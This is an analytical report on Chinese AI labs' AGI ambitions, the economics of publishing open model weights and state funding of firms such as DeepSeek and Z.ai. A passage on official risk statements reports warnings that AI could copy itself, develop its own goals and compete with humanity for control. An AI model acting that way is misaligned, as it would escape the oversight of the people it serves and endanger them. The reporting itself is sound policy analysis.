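Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Thompson also interviewed, says Moonshot has two goals, AGI and globalisation. That combination suits a company that earns more than half its revenue abroad. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, was one of the main speakers at AGI-Next, a meeting that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026. But a stated goal and a conference speech are weak evidence of what Moonshot would do if research and revenue conflicted. Its negotiations for a share of American cloud companies' income from Kimi K3 are stronger evidence that it cares about money.

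Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has made the most confident prediction. In June 2026 Elon Musk suggested that a Chinese company would match Fable, Anthropic's best model at the time, in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just been ranked No 2 globally, according to Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*.

Tang had an obvious reason to sound confident, since Z.ai's share price depended on what investors expected. The shares had risen more than 18-fold since the company listed in January, 聯合新聞網 reported, and it was worth 934 billion Hong Kong dollars after a year in which it had taken in about 700 million yuan. Tang's promise is also little evidence that Z.ai was trying to build AGI first, because he was promising to match a model that an American company had already released.

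The evidence of Z.ai's interest in AGI is stronger. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described a system that would act in the physical world, learn from the results and modify itself. Z.ai also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Qian concedes that Zhang's remarks came just before the company went public and might be hype. She takes them more seriously because university researchers and scientists close to the state describe much the same design. These researchers have their own reasons to promote it, such as winning grants, but they can't be trying to raise Z.ai's share price.

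### Alibaba

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), has gone further than any of them in public. In September 2025 he told the company's annual technology conference that AGI now looked inevitable and was only a beginning, which would lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans and can keep improving itself. The technology writer Afra, who published the speech in English, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. According to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), NBC News contrasted the speech with the common view that China cares only about practical uses of AI.

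Wu then explained how Alibaba would profit. He said AI would become the electricity of a new era and Alibaba would supply it, investing 380 billion yuan over three years. The company's shares jumped. The editor who introduced Afra's column thought Wu seemed sincere, but that the share price and the growth of the cloud business probably explained more about Alibaba's new message than anything else.

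Wu's speech a year later followed the same pattern. He predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9 per cent of the world's cognitive work, as they already do 99.9 per cent of its physical work. The foundations of that era would be models, chips and cloud computing, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, and Alibaba sells all three. Wu presented a new Alibaba chip at the same event.

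Another of Wu's remarks seems to contradict Lee directly. In May 2026 Wu said that profit margins were secondary (Neerman, 2026, *Alibaba excels in AI, but sees its “secondary” profits melt away*) and that Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had announced. Alibaba has acted on this. Its quarterly profit fell by 75 per cent as it spent on AI infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). The company also decided to issue 80 billion Hong Kong dollars' worth of new shares and spend all the proceeds on this infrastructure, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews.

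But a company can accept low margins for some years because it expects to sell far more later, as Pinduoduo and Meituan did. Alibaba is aiming for $100 billion in revenue from AI and cloud computing over five years, according to Modern Retail's *Alibaba's vision for the agentic era comes into focus* (2026). Wu may believe what he says about superintelligence and still see it as Alibaba's biggest business opportunity ever. He is the clearest example of a Chinese executive who treats AGI as a means to profit. This fits Lee's view of what companies want better than his assumption that profit-seeking companies have little reason to race.

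### What founders gain from talking about AGI

All these statements came from people who had something to sell or someone to persuade. Talk of AGI makes a company sound more valuable and exciting to investors and recruits. But the government has mostly asked for useful applications, so a laboratory that depends on its goodwill does better to sound practical when speaking to officials. Qian found that state-backed laboratories justify research aimed at AGI by presenting it as part of the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

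Chinese executives have also had reason to avoid talking about grand visions. After Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped the record share sale of Alibaba's sister company Ant, and a wider crackdown on technology companies followed. Afra thinks this made many founders afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. A company may therefore be more ambitious than its silence about AGI suggests, though constant talk of AGI may also overstate a company's ambition.

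Two executives who both say they are building AGI may mean different systems and expect them at very different times. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. Many Chinese scientists who do use it to mean human-level intelligence think it will require robots that learn from the physical world, while American laboratories are more inclined to expect it from software that writes better software.

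### What the companies do

What Chinese companies do is better evidence than what they say, but much of it fits either a race to AGI or a commercial motive. According to Qian, other Chinese companies regard MiniMax as purely commercial, yet it reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Z.ai and Moonshot are also investing heavily in coding agents. An American who expects AGI to come from automated programming would see this as a race towards it. But customers also pay for coding agents, and the agents save a company's own engineers time, so MiniMax had reason to build them whether or not it believed in AGI.

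A company's priorities are clearer when it has to choose between research and products. Alibaba moved closer to products in March 2026, when it put its AI work into a new unit called Alibaba Token Hub. Wu told investors that the critical priority was to integrate models tightly with applications. Lin Junyang, the researcher who led work on the Qwen models, had announced days earlier that he was leaving, though the timing doesn't prove that he left because of the change. Alibaba had also planned to spend about $431 million over the Lunar New Year to attract people to its Qwen app, and its bubble tea giveaway overwhelmed some shops. DeepSeek, which has no sales staff, has largely put research ahead of products.

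When costs rose, Lee's 01.AI gave up training large models, while Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun continued. A belief in AGI or the need to attract capital could explain their decision. Ivan Su of the research firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that stalling would threaten the smaller developers' survival.

Chinese companies' choice of research problems is the best evidence that few of them are trying to be first. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Tencent, said that people in China still preferred safer problems. Once someone has shown that a method works, he said, Chinese teams are confident of mastering it within months. They are more reluctant to take up a question that may have no answer, and he gave continual learning as an example, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. A company trying to reach AGI first would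 have to take on such questions, because nobody else would have solved them yet. Continual learning is also next on Liang's list, which is another reason to treat DeepSeek as an exception.

Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies are serious about AGI, but he told Thompson that these companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to deal with the hard problems of safety and security, and hope to build on the results.

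This supports Lee's conclusion, though a preference for profit may not be the main reason. The researchers' accounts suggest that many companies want AGI but don't think they can get there first. If so, better chips or a lucky discovery could change their plans without changing their motives.

### The government's aims

The Chinese state could want to win a race to AGI even if its companies did not. Its main AI policy, however, is about use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI+ plan, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). It contains these targets, as OhmyNews summarises them:

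| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | More than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents |
| 2030 | More than 90 per cent adoption |
| 2035 | Full entry into an AI economy and AI society |

A country could meet the first two targets with existing models, or with models that lag the best American ones. Afra quotes Sheehan's comment that the plan did not present AGI as the force behind these changes and focused fairly little on frontier models. Its purpose was to use roughly present-day AI to meet the Communist Party's economic, social and political goals.

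Many observers have concluded that the United States and China are in different races. The journalist Patrick McGee contrasted an American bet on superintelligence with a Chinese effort to put "good enough" AI into factories, hospitals and logistics. A *New York Times* opinion piece from May 2026, republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next, said that most Chinese policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon.

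President Xi Jinping's remarks partly fit this picture. In a January 2026 speech, he called AI an epoch-making transformation comparable to the industrial revolution, but warned provincial governments against reckless spending after an earlier building boom had left data centres idle, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He would probably worry less about idle data centres if he believed that AGI was close and that the winner would take everything. Sheehan told Thompson that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to improve many industries and have not settled on AGI as the goal.

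There were signs of change in March 2026, when the Five-Year Plan included an instruction to explore ways of developing AGI. Officials had used the same Chinese term in 2017, when it could be read as general-purpose AI. The 2026 plan lists general-purpose models separately, so they must have meant something else by the term this time. Qian still describes Beijing as curious about AGI rather than convinced by it, and notes that the goal does not appear in the plan's executive summary. But she also traces how the idea reached the leadership. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi.

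Official language about competition has hardened as well. In September 2026 a top official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Beijing has also begun to treat DeepSeek and other frontier developers as national assets, as it once treated steelworks and shipyards, according to a Bloomberg report cited in HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI*. These are signs that the government wants a strong AI industry, but they don't show that it wants AGI first, since a state can protect an industry without expecting one breakthrough to decide the future.

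Chinese officials have also become more open about the dangers of very advanced AI. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI risks, but he was mainly concerned with political stability, foreign spying and technological dependence, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. In November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

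The *Qiushi* article may represent only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. Still, anyone who writes about an intelligence explosion is taking seriously the possibility behind American fears of a race. That possibility could lead Chinese leaders towards an agreement to limit the danger, or persuade them that they must not let the United States get there first.

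## Why Chinese companies publish their model weights

Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to publish their model weights, and these reasons explain most of what the companies have done. This supports Lee's second claim, that open weights come from market competition. But publishing has spread the models much faster than it has made money for their developers, because anyone who downloads a model can also sell it.

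### How a free model can make money

Publishing the weights lets customers test a model without signing a contract, adapt it to their own data and keep that data on their own machines. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70 per cent of his daily work, according to The Business Times' *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, according to Money.bg, a Bulgarian site retelling a CNN report. Users like these may pay the developer nothing, so to earn money from the model's popularity, the developer has to sell something that is harder to copy than the weights.

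The most direct way for a developer to make money from an open model is to sell access through its own API. The largest open models need racks of expensive chips, so most customers would rather pay someone else to run them. The developer knows the model best and has it first. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights within two weeks, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about ten days before the date it had set for publishing the weights. Until the weights are published, the developer is the only seller.

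Alibaba rents servers to customers who run Qwen, and it can also rent them to customers who prefer DeepSeek. Other companies charge to install a model on a customer's premises, which suits banks and public bodies that want to keep their data on site. These customers could download the weights themselves, but many would rather pay for installation, adaptation and support. Z.ai earned 74 per cent of its 2025 revenue this way, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026).

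Publishing can also help with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers get a great sense of achievement from seeing others follow their work. Publishing can raise a company's value too, at least temporarily. Z.ai's value peaked at $137 billion in June, after the release of GLM-5.2, and selling a small stake at that price would have raised more money than years of API sales. Its shares have since fallen more than 85 per cent, and MiniMax's fell below their issue price in November, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*.

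A shortage of chips gives a company one more reason to publish its model weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, that open weights let a developer draw on computing capacity that other companies have already built. Z.ai and Moonshot could never serve the whole world from their own servers, but American cloud companies can serve their models. Chan thinks chip limits make openness more attractive but don't fully explain it.

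### Why followers gain more than leaders

A company with the best model can charge a high price, because customers who need that quality can't get it elsewhere. The American research group Epoch AI estimates that, after direct costs, Anthropic keeps 85 per cent of what customers pay to use its Opus 4.8 model through its API. If Anthropic published the weights, other companies would soon sell the same model for less, and competitors could study how it works.

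A company with the fifth-best model has much less to lose by publishing its weights, because it can't charge a premium anyway. Its main problem may be getting anyone to try the model. According to iFeng, nearly 1,000 language models are competing in China.

Chinese companies also face distrust abroad. A foreign business may refuse to send its data to a Chinese API but be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told The Business Times that the United States lacks a good product for customers who want a model that is both cheap and under their control.

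Free models also hurt the leaders by forcing them to lower their prices. In August OpenAI was preparing to cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models by 80 and 20 per cent, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. But other Chinese developers face the same pressure. The Los Angeles Times article *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) describes a "DeepSeek death zone" for any model that costs more than DeepSeek's but is no better.

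Publishing is therefore a sensible choice for each follower, even if followers as a group earn less as a result. A company's interests may change if it catches up, because it would then have a premium to protect.

### The cost of letting anyone sell the model

In *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)*, Alderson distinguishes the fixed cost of training a model, which comes before any sales, from the cost of serving it, which grows with use. A company that trains a model has to recover both costs, while one that downloads the weights only has to cover serving.

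An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that:

- a developer spends $60 million on training a model;
- serving it costs any company 5 cents per million tokens;
- the developer charges 20 cents per million tokens;
- customers use 12 trillion tokens a week, roughly the weekly use of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in November 2026.

If nobody else can sell the model, the developer makes 15 cents on every million tokens, or $1.8 million a week, and recovers the training cost in 33 weeks. If it instead publishes the weights and other hosts offer the same model for 8 cents, those hosts make 3 cents per million tokens from the first day, because they have no training cost to recover. The developer then has to cut its price or lose customers.

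| What happens | Profit per million tokens, before training | Developer's weekly tokens | Weeks to recover $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is the only seller, at 20 cents | 15 cents | 12 trillion | 33 |
| Developer stays at 20 cents and loses three-quarters of the use | 15 cents | 3 trillion | 133 |
| Developer cuts its price to 8 cents and keeps all the use | 3 cents | 12 trillion | 167 |
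| Competition pushes the price to 6 cents | 1 cent | 12 trillion | 500 |

At 5 cents, the developer would never recover the money. Even recovering it in 133 weeks would be far too slow for a product that goes out of date within months.

Two of the assumptions are pessimistic. A lower price would probably attract more use, although at 8 cents use would have to grow fivefold for the developer to earn as much as it did as the only provider. The developer may also be able to serve the model more cheaply than its rivals. DeepSeek seems able to do this, since Epoch puts its API's gross margin at 70 to 80 per cent, while Z.ai reported 24.6 per cent for the first half of 2026. These figures come from a *South China Morning Post* article (2026) that the Russian site ИноСМИ translated. Alibaba owns the newspaper.

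Other hosts undercut DeepSeek despite its low costs. On 16 September they were selling its V4 Pro model for as much as 87 per cent below the official price, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar*, a Turkish report on Epoch's research. DeepSeek had just raised that price. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

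That 8 per cent probably understates DeepSeek's position. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its users are unusually likely to find the cheapest host. The figure also excludes customers who use DeepSeek's own API directly.

### GLM-5.3 Flash

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash shows how quickly undercutting can happen. On 20 August 2026, the company put the model on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode under a false name, Ox Alpha, to see how developers would react. The model processed about 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in six days, which made it the biggest launch in the site's history.

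On 26 August Z.ai revealed that the model was its own and published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work without paying its creator. Z.ai's shares rose more than 12 per cent in the next trading session. The American company Cloudflare began offering the model the same day, as it announced in *Z.ai GLM-5.3 Flash now available on Workers AI* (2026).

The official price of GLM-5.3-Flash was $0.15 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $0.50 per million output tokens (the text the model writes), according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Z.ai charged half that for the first two weeks, hoping customers would use its own servers, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of a *New York Times* article.

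Epoch's figures show what happened next on OpenRouter:

| | The day after release | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts offering the model | 12 | 26 |
| Z.ai's share of the model's tokens | 88% | 22% |

By then eight hosts were charging less than Z.ai. Total use of the model had risen by 17 per cent, but Z.ai was serving 70 per cent fewer tokens a day. Its half-price offer had ended about a week before the second count, so some customers probably left because Z.ai's price had doubled. They could leave easily because other hosts sold the same model.

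On 12 October, *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex, listed 35 providers. Seventeen of them charged less than Z.ai for input. Ten of those also charged less for output, but five charged more, so the best choice depended on the customer's work. Some cheap hosts ran a more compressed version of the model, which takes less memory but can make its answers slightly worse. Compression does not explain all of the difference, because StreamLake ran the model at the same precision as Z.ai and charged 60 per cent less for both input and output.

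The *New York Times* found that by November about 20 hosts were charging less than Z.ai. The company had won a large audience for the model and then lost most of the OpenRouter sales. It had become more exposed to such competition in 2026, as it moved from installing models for customers to selling API access, which any host with the weights can also sell.

In September 2026, Lee told Securities Times that open source had been an extremely successful strategy for Chinese AI companies, but that they still had to work out how to make a profit.

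### Downloads and tokens are not revenue

Open weights have attracted many users. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded open model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. By August 2026 it had passed three billion downloads, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. But downloads don't measure the number of customers, because one company's software may fetch the same files many times, and someone who tries a model once and deletes it counts as much as someone who builds a business on it.

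Token counts are better evidence, because they measure how much people use a model. In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the top nine models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent of the total. A year earlier the weekly total was 7 trillion, and the top nine included one Chinese model. In July nearly half of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter went to Chinese models, up from about 11 per cent at the start of the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability*.

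OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out AI companies' own APIs, the big cloud services, consumer apps and models that customers run themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their sales through channels it doesn't count, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is probably lower than their share on OpenRouter.

Even on OpenRouter, Chinese models lead in tokens but not in sales, because their prices are much lower. In August, The Business Times looked at nearly 30 kinds of task and found that Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven.

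DeepSeek's most popular model, which was also the most heavily used on OpenRouter, processed 65 trillion tokens there in the week to 22 November. DeepSeek's lowest price in October was 15 cents per million input tokens, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). At that price, customers would have paid about $10 million. If DeepSeek received 8 per cent of that, the share Epoch found for DeepSeek's models in general, it would have earned about $800,000. The true amount could be higher or lower, because output costs more than input and text that the system has recently processed costs less.

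Growth in token use can also mislead about what customers will pay. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports that use of DeepSeek's models kept growing after the company raised its API prices in August, and quotes an analyst who found this especially impressive. But customers could avoid the increase by choosing another host, so growth on OpenRouter doesn't show that they accepted the higher prices.

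### Do the companies act like businesses?

Chinese companies have mostly kept back what they could sell more profitably, which suggests that they publish weights for business reasons. If they did it mainly because of a government plan, they would probably publish even when it hurt their sales.

ByteDance, which has the largest consumer audience, has published some smaller models but sells its main Doubao models only as a service. Alibaba published many Qwen models in 2025 but kept its best, Qwen3-Max, closed. Lee's own 01.AI published early Yi models but sold Yi-Lightning, its most successful, only through an API. But The Daily Upside describes Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight.

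Companies that still publish their best models have started to charge more for them. DeepSeek raised its prices as much as fourfold in August. Kimi K3 costs more than earlier Chinese open models, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* points out that this is a burden for the poorer countries Beijing wants to win over. K3's licence also requires some large hosts to share their revenue with Moonshot. In October Amazon added Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service, reportedly under a deal that gives Z.ai a share of the income. The weights remain public, but these arrangements would give the developers some of the money that hosts now keep. It is too early to know how much.

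This conduct is evidence against the idea that the state simply told companies to give their models away. It is weaker evidence against milder forms of influence, because officials could encourage openness, as they have, and still let each company decide which models to publish and what to charge. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, which would limit the openness it has encouraged.

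American companies have published weights too. Meta did the most to popularise the practice when it released Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories first built their own models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Meta earned its money from advertising and had no model business to protect. In July 2026 the American start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use, as the investor Tomasz Tunguz notes. The company sells a service that adapts models to customers' needs, so it benefits when people have a good model to adapt. OpenAI has published smaller models while keeping its best ones closed.

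Washington has encouraged open weights since July 2025, so the later American releases had some official support. But Llama came out two years earlier, which shows that a company can choose openness for its own reasons. The American companies with the best models keep them closed, which fits the idea that followers gain most from openness. Nearly all Chinese developers trail those companies, and that may be why openness is so much more common in China. However, this comparison can't show how much official encouragement contributed.

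In early 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched their American counterparts, according to Fortune. Because the weights were public, developers around the world could check the models for themselves, and DeepSeek became famous within weeks with almost no marketing. The most direct evidence for Lee's view is what other Chinese companies did next.

Once good models were free, a closed model that was only slightly better became hard to sell. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had been China's best-known defender of closed models and predicted that open ones would fall behind. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would publish its next Ernie model, and Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much opening its best models could help adoption. Moonshot had kept its main Kimi models closed but published the weights of Kimi K2 that July.

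Officials also embraced DeepSeek in early 2025, so the timing alone doesn't show whether competition or political approval led companies to publish their weights. Li's explanation was commercial, though, and Baidu had a clear business reason to change course. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen models since 2023, so DeepSeek didn't start the practice in China, but it left fewer companies thinking they could keep their best models closed and stay competitive.

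Competition explains these imitators better than it explains DeepSeek, although Lee pointed especially to DeepSeek. In his 2024 interview with 36Kr, Liang said that open source was more a matter of culture than of business, and that a company earns respect by giving something away. DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy at the time. Its rivals had to respond to what it gave away, regardless of its motives.

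## How far the Chinese state funds and directs AI companies

The Chinese state invests in AI companies, encourages them to share their models and has stopped some of them from importing chips they wanted. Lee's second claim denies that the state told anyone to publish model weights, and there is little evidence that it did. His supporting remark to *Fortune*, that Chinese companies are "venture funded just like the American companies", is less accurate.

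### Permitting, encouraging, funding and directing

A government can be involved in what a company does to very different degrees:

| Degree | What the government does | A Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting | Allows something it could stop | Letting companies publish model weights |
| Encouraging | Praises or rewards it | Xi Jinping's speech in favour of openness in July 2026 |
| Funding | Buys shares, lends money or pays for equipment | The national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek |
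| Directing | Tells companies to do something they would not otherwise do, and can make them obey | Keeping Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country |

Lee denies only that the state directed companies to publish their weights. Proof that it allowed or encouraged them to publish, or that it funded them, would not refute him. Hangzhou, for example, funded Lee's own company, 01.AI.

It is not always clear, though, when the state is directing a company. A state shareholder with voting rights can press for changes, and a company that needs many official permissions may try to guess what officials want before they ask. Such pressure leaves little evidence. Direction is easiest to recognise when a company gives up something valuable because officials told it to.

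### State money in venture funding

PitchBook counted more than 140 Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that there were fewer than ten a year before 2018. The count includes every deal that such an investor joined, however small its contribution, so it doesn't show what share of the funding came from the state.

That share is hard to work out because state money often reaches companies through other funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tracks this money through China's government guidance funds. In a typical guidance fund, a government agency makes the investment decisions and can veto a deal. State-owned companies and banks often supply part of the capital.

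The researchers combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company register. They identified 1,863 government funds, which had $912 billion in capital for all industries by mid-2023. When one of these funds had invested in another fund, the researchers traced the money through up to four layers of investment. This linked more than 90 per cent of the money to companies that make goods or provide services.

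The government funds had put almost three-quarters of their money into other funds rather than directly into companies. An investor that looks private in a list of shareholders may therefore be investing some public money, and a count of government-linked deals could miss that money.

AI companies received $184 billion of the total. The researchers identified these companies by searching their registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", but also "automation" and "big data", so many of the 9,623 recipients probably have little to do with language models. AI companies received 23 per cent of the money invested by government funds and 21 per cent of the money invested by private funds, so by this measure the state did not favour AI much more than private investors did.

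Private funds invested mainly in AI companies in the rich coastal regions, while government funds also invested in poorer provinces. At the time of investment, the average company with private backing had produced three times as much software as the average company with government backing. By the end of 2023, the government-backed companies had increased their output by about 500 per cent, faster than the privately backed ones, but they still produced less in total.

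More than 4,000 AI companies received both government and private investment, and the government invested first in about 71 per cent of them. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a sign of which companies will fit future policy, but say some may be investing to gain political connections or a chance to profit from corruption. The study is descriptive and can't show which explanation is right. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, says it is also unclear whether the innovation justifies the expense.

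These findings make it harder to separate serving investors from serving the state, as Lee's remark does. If private investors back a company partly because officials like it, its managers have a commercial reason to keep officials happy. The data end in 2023, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were new, so they are less informative about today's leading AI developers.

More recent evidence suggests that state money matters more for chips than for models. Kaidi Gao, an analyst at PitchBook, told Fortune that the state knows it can't match the world's AI giants and invests where its capital is easiest to use, in semiconductors, computing infrastructure and hardware. Rhodium Group also expects any larger state-led investment to go mainly to chips rather than to frontier laboratories. Lee Shih Ta (2026) writes in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that China set up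 a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan in 2025, and that in 2026 it was reportedly considering a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. He points out that the state can fund such projects but can't make customers pay for AI.

### What officials want in return

Local governments have their own reasons to invest in start-ups. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, reports that superiors judge city and provincial leaders on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Local governments offered start-ups office space, some computing power and access to these leaders. Both central and local governments wanted shares in start-ups, but companies planning to expand abroad often resisted because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

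Z.ai shows what a city may hope to get by investing in an AI company. In March 2025 the company, then called Zhipu, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including two state-backed ones in Hangzhou, according to *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, HotNews.ro's Romanian account of a Reuters report. Zhipu said it would use the money to improve its GLM model and serve businesses in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta.

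The stated plan to serve local businesses is a more likely sign of what Hangzhou wanted than the new open-source models announced in the same statement. Zhipu had been publishing model weights since 2023, and DeepSeek had just made it harder for smaller developers to sell closed models, so Zhipu may well have released the new models without any request from the investors.

The central government has intervened more directly in who may invest. Fortune reports that in April 2026 China's top planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its approval. Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus had alarmed Chinese officials. The United States has banned American investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025. Chinese start-ups can still raise venture capital within these limits.

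### DeepSeek's investors

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek largely through High-Flyer, his hedge fund, and long refused outside money. DeepSeek published V3 and R1 before it had any outside shareholders, state or private. This supports Lee's denial of a government plan but not his explanation that companies "just want to serve their investors".

The cost of computing power and staff changed Liang's mind in 2026. DeepSeek has since completed two large funding rounds:

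| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | 350 to 450 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL |
| State-linked investors | The national AI fund | China Mobile, China Telecom and others |

CATL is a battery maker, and China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned telephone companies. The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* (2026) gives the amounts for June's largest investors, and World Journal's Chinese-language report *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives the autumn figures. Together the two rounds raised more than two and a half times the size of the national AI fund.

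DeepSeek never announced its June funding round, and sources disagree about the company's valuation. Some of the best evidence is a stock-exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested in a fund that bought a small stake. The filing implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The Business Times, citing people who knew of the deal, reports about 450 billion yuan.

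In May, Fortune described the deal as a cheque from the Chinese government, with the state's semiconductor fund as lead investor. Later reports name the national AI fund instead and give the state a smaller role. Liang, Tencent and CATL supplied 35 billion of the 51 billion yuan. The AI fund and at least six other investors put up the remaining 16 billion, so the fund probably holds well under 5 per cent of the company.

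The state fund got better terms than the other investors. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, hold their stakes for five years and give up voting rights. The state fund bought its shares directly, kept its votes and can sell sooner, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relies on a Reuters report. The fund has too few votes to outvote Liang, but the exception suggests that the state wanted more than a financial return. DeepSeek also has reason to listen to the fund because the state, which owns it, decides which chips may enter the country.

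Demand for the second round was so strong that DeepSeek raised about twice its original target, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). State investors provided more than a fifth of the money, World Journal reports. Investors in the round received about 17 per cent of DeepSeek in total, so a fifth of that would be about 3.5 per cent. Some state investors stayed out because they would not join the partnership, and those that took part had almost no room to negotiate, which suggests that DeepSeek did not badly need the state's money.

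Graylin and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's high value partly reflects an expectation that the state will support it in the long run. If so, the state's backing is worth much more to DeepSeek than the money the state has invested. But many industrial investors also wanted to work with DeepSeek on applications, while financial firms cared more about its price and expected returns.

DeepSeek also plans to sell shares to the public. It has hired CITIC Securities, a state-controlled broker that invested in the second round, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. This technology exchange accepts unprofitable companies, but a listing there would need approval from mainland regulators. Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026) reports that Liang hopes to use the proceeds to keep key staff, after some left for better-funded rivals. Moonshot has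 applied to list in Hong Kong, where Z.ai and MiniMax already trade.

### Which came first, open models or official support?

The Chinese government favoured open source in AI long before DeepSeek, but its most prominent endorsements came after companies had shown what open models could do:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council's national AI plan lists open source among its principles |
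| 2023 | Zhipu and Alibaba publish their first open language models |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and R1 |
| July 2025 | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan supports open-source communities |
| August 2025 | The AI+ plan includes measures to promote open source |
| July 2026 | Xi makes openness the central theme of a speech in Shanghai |

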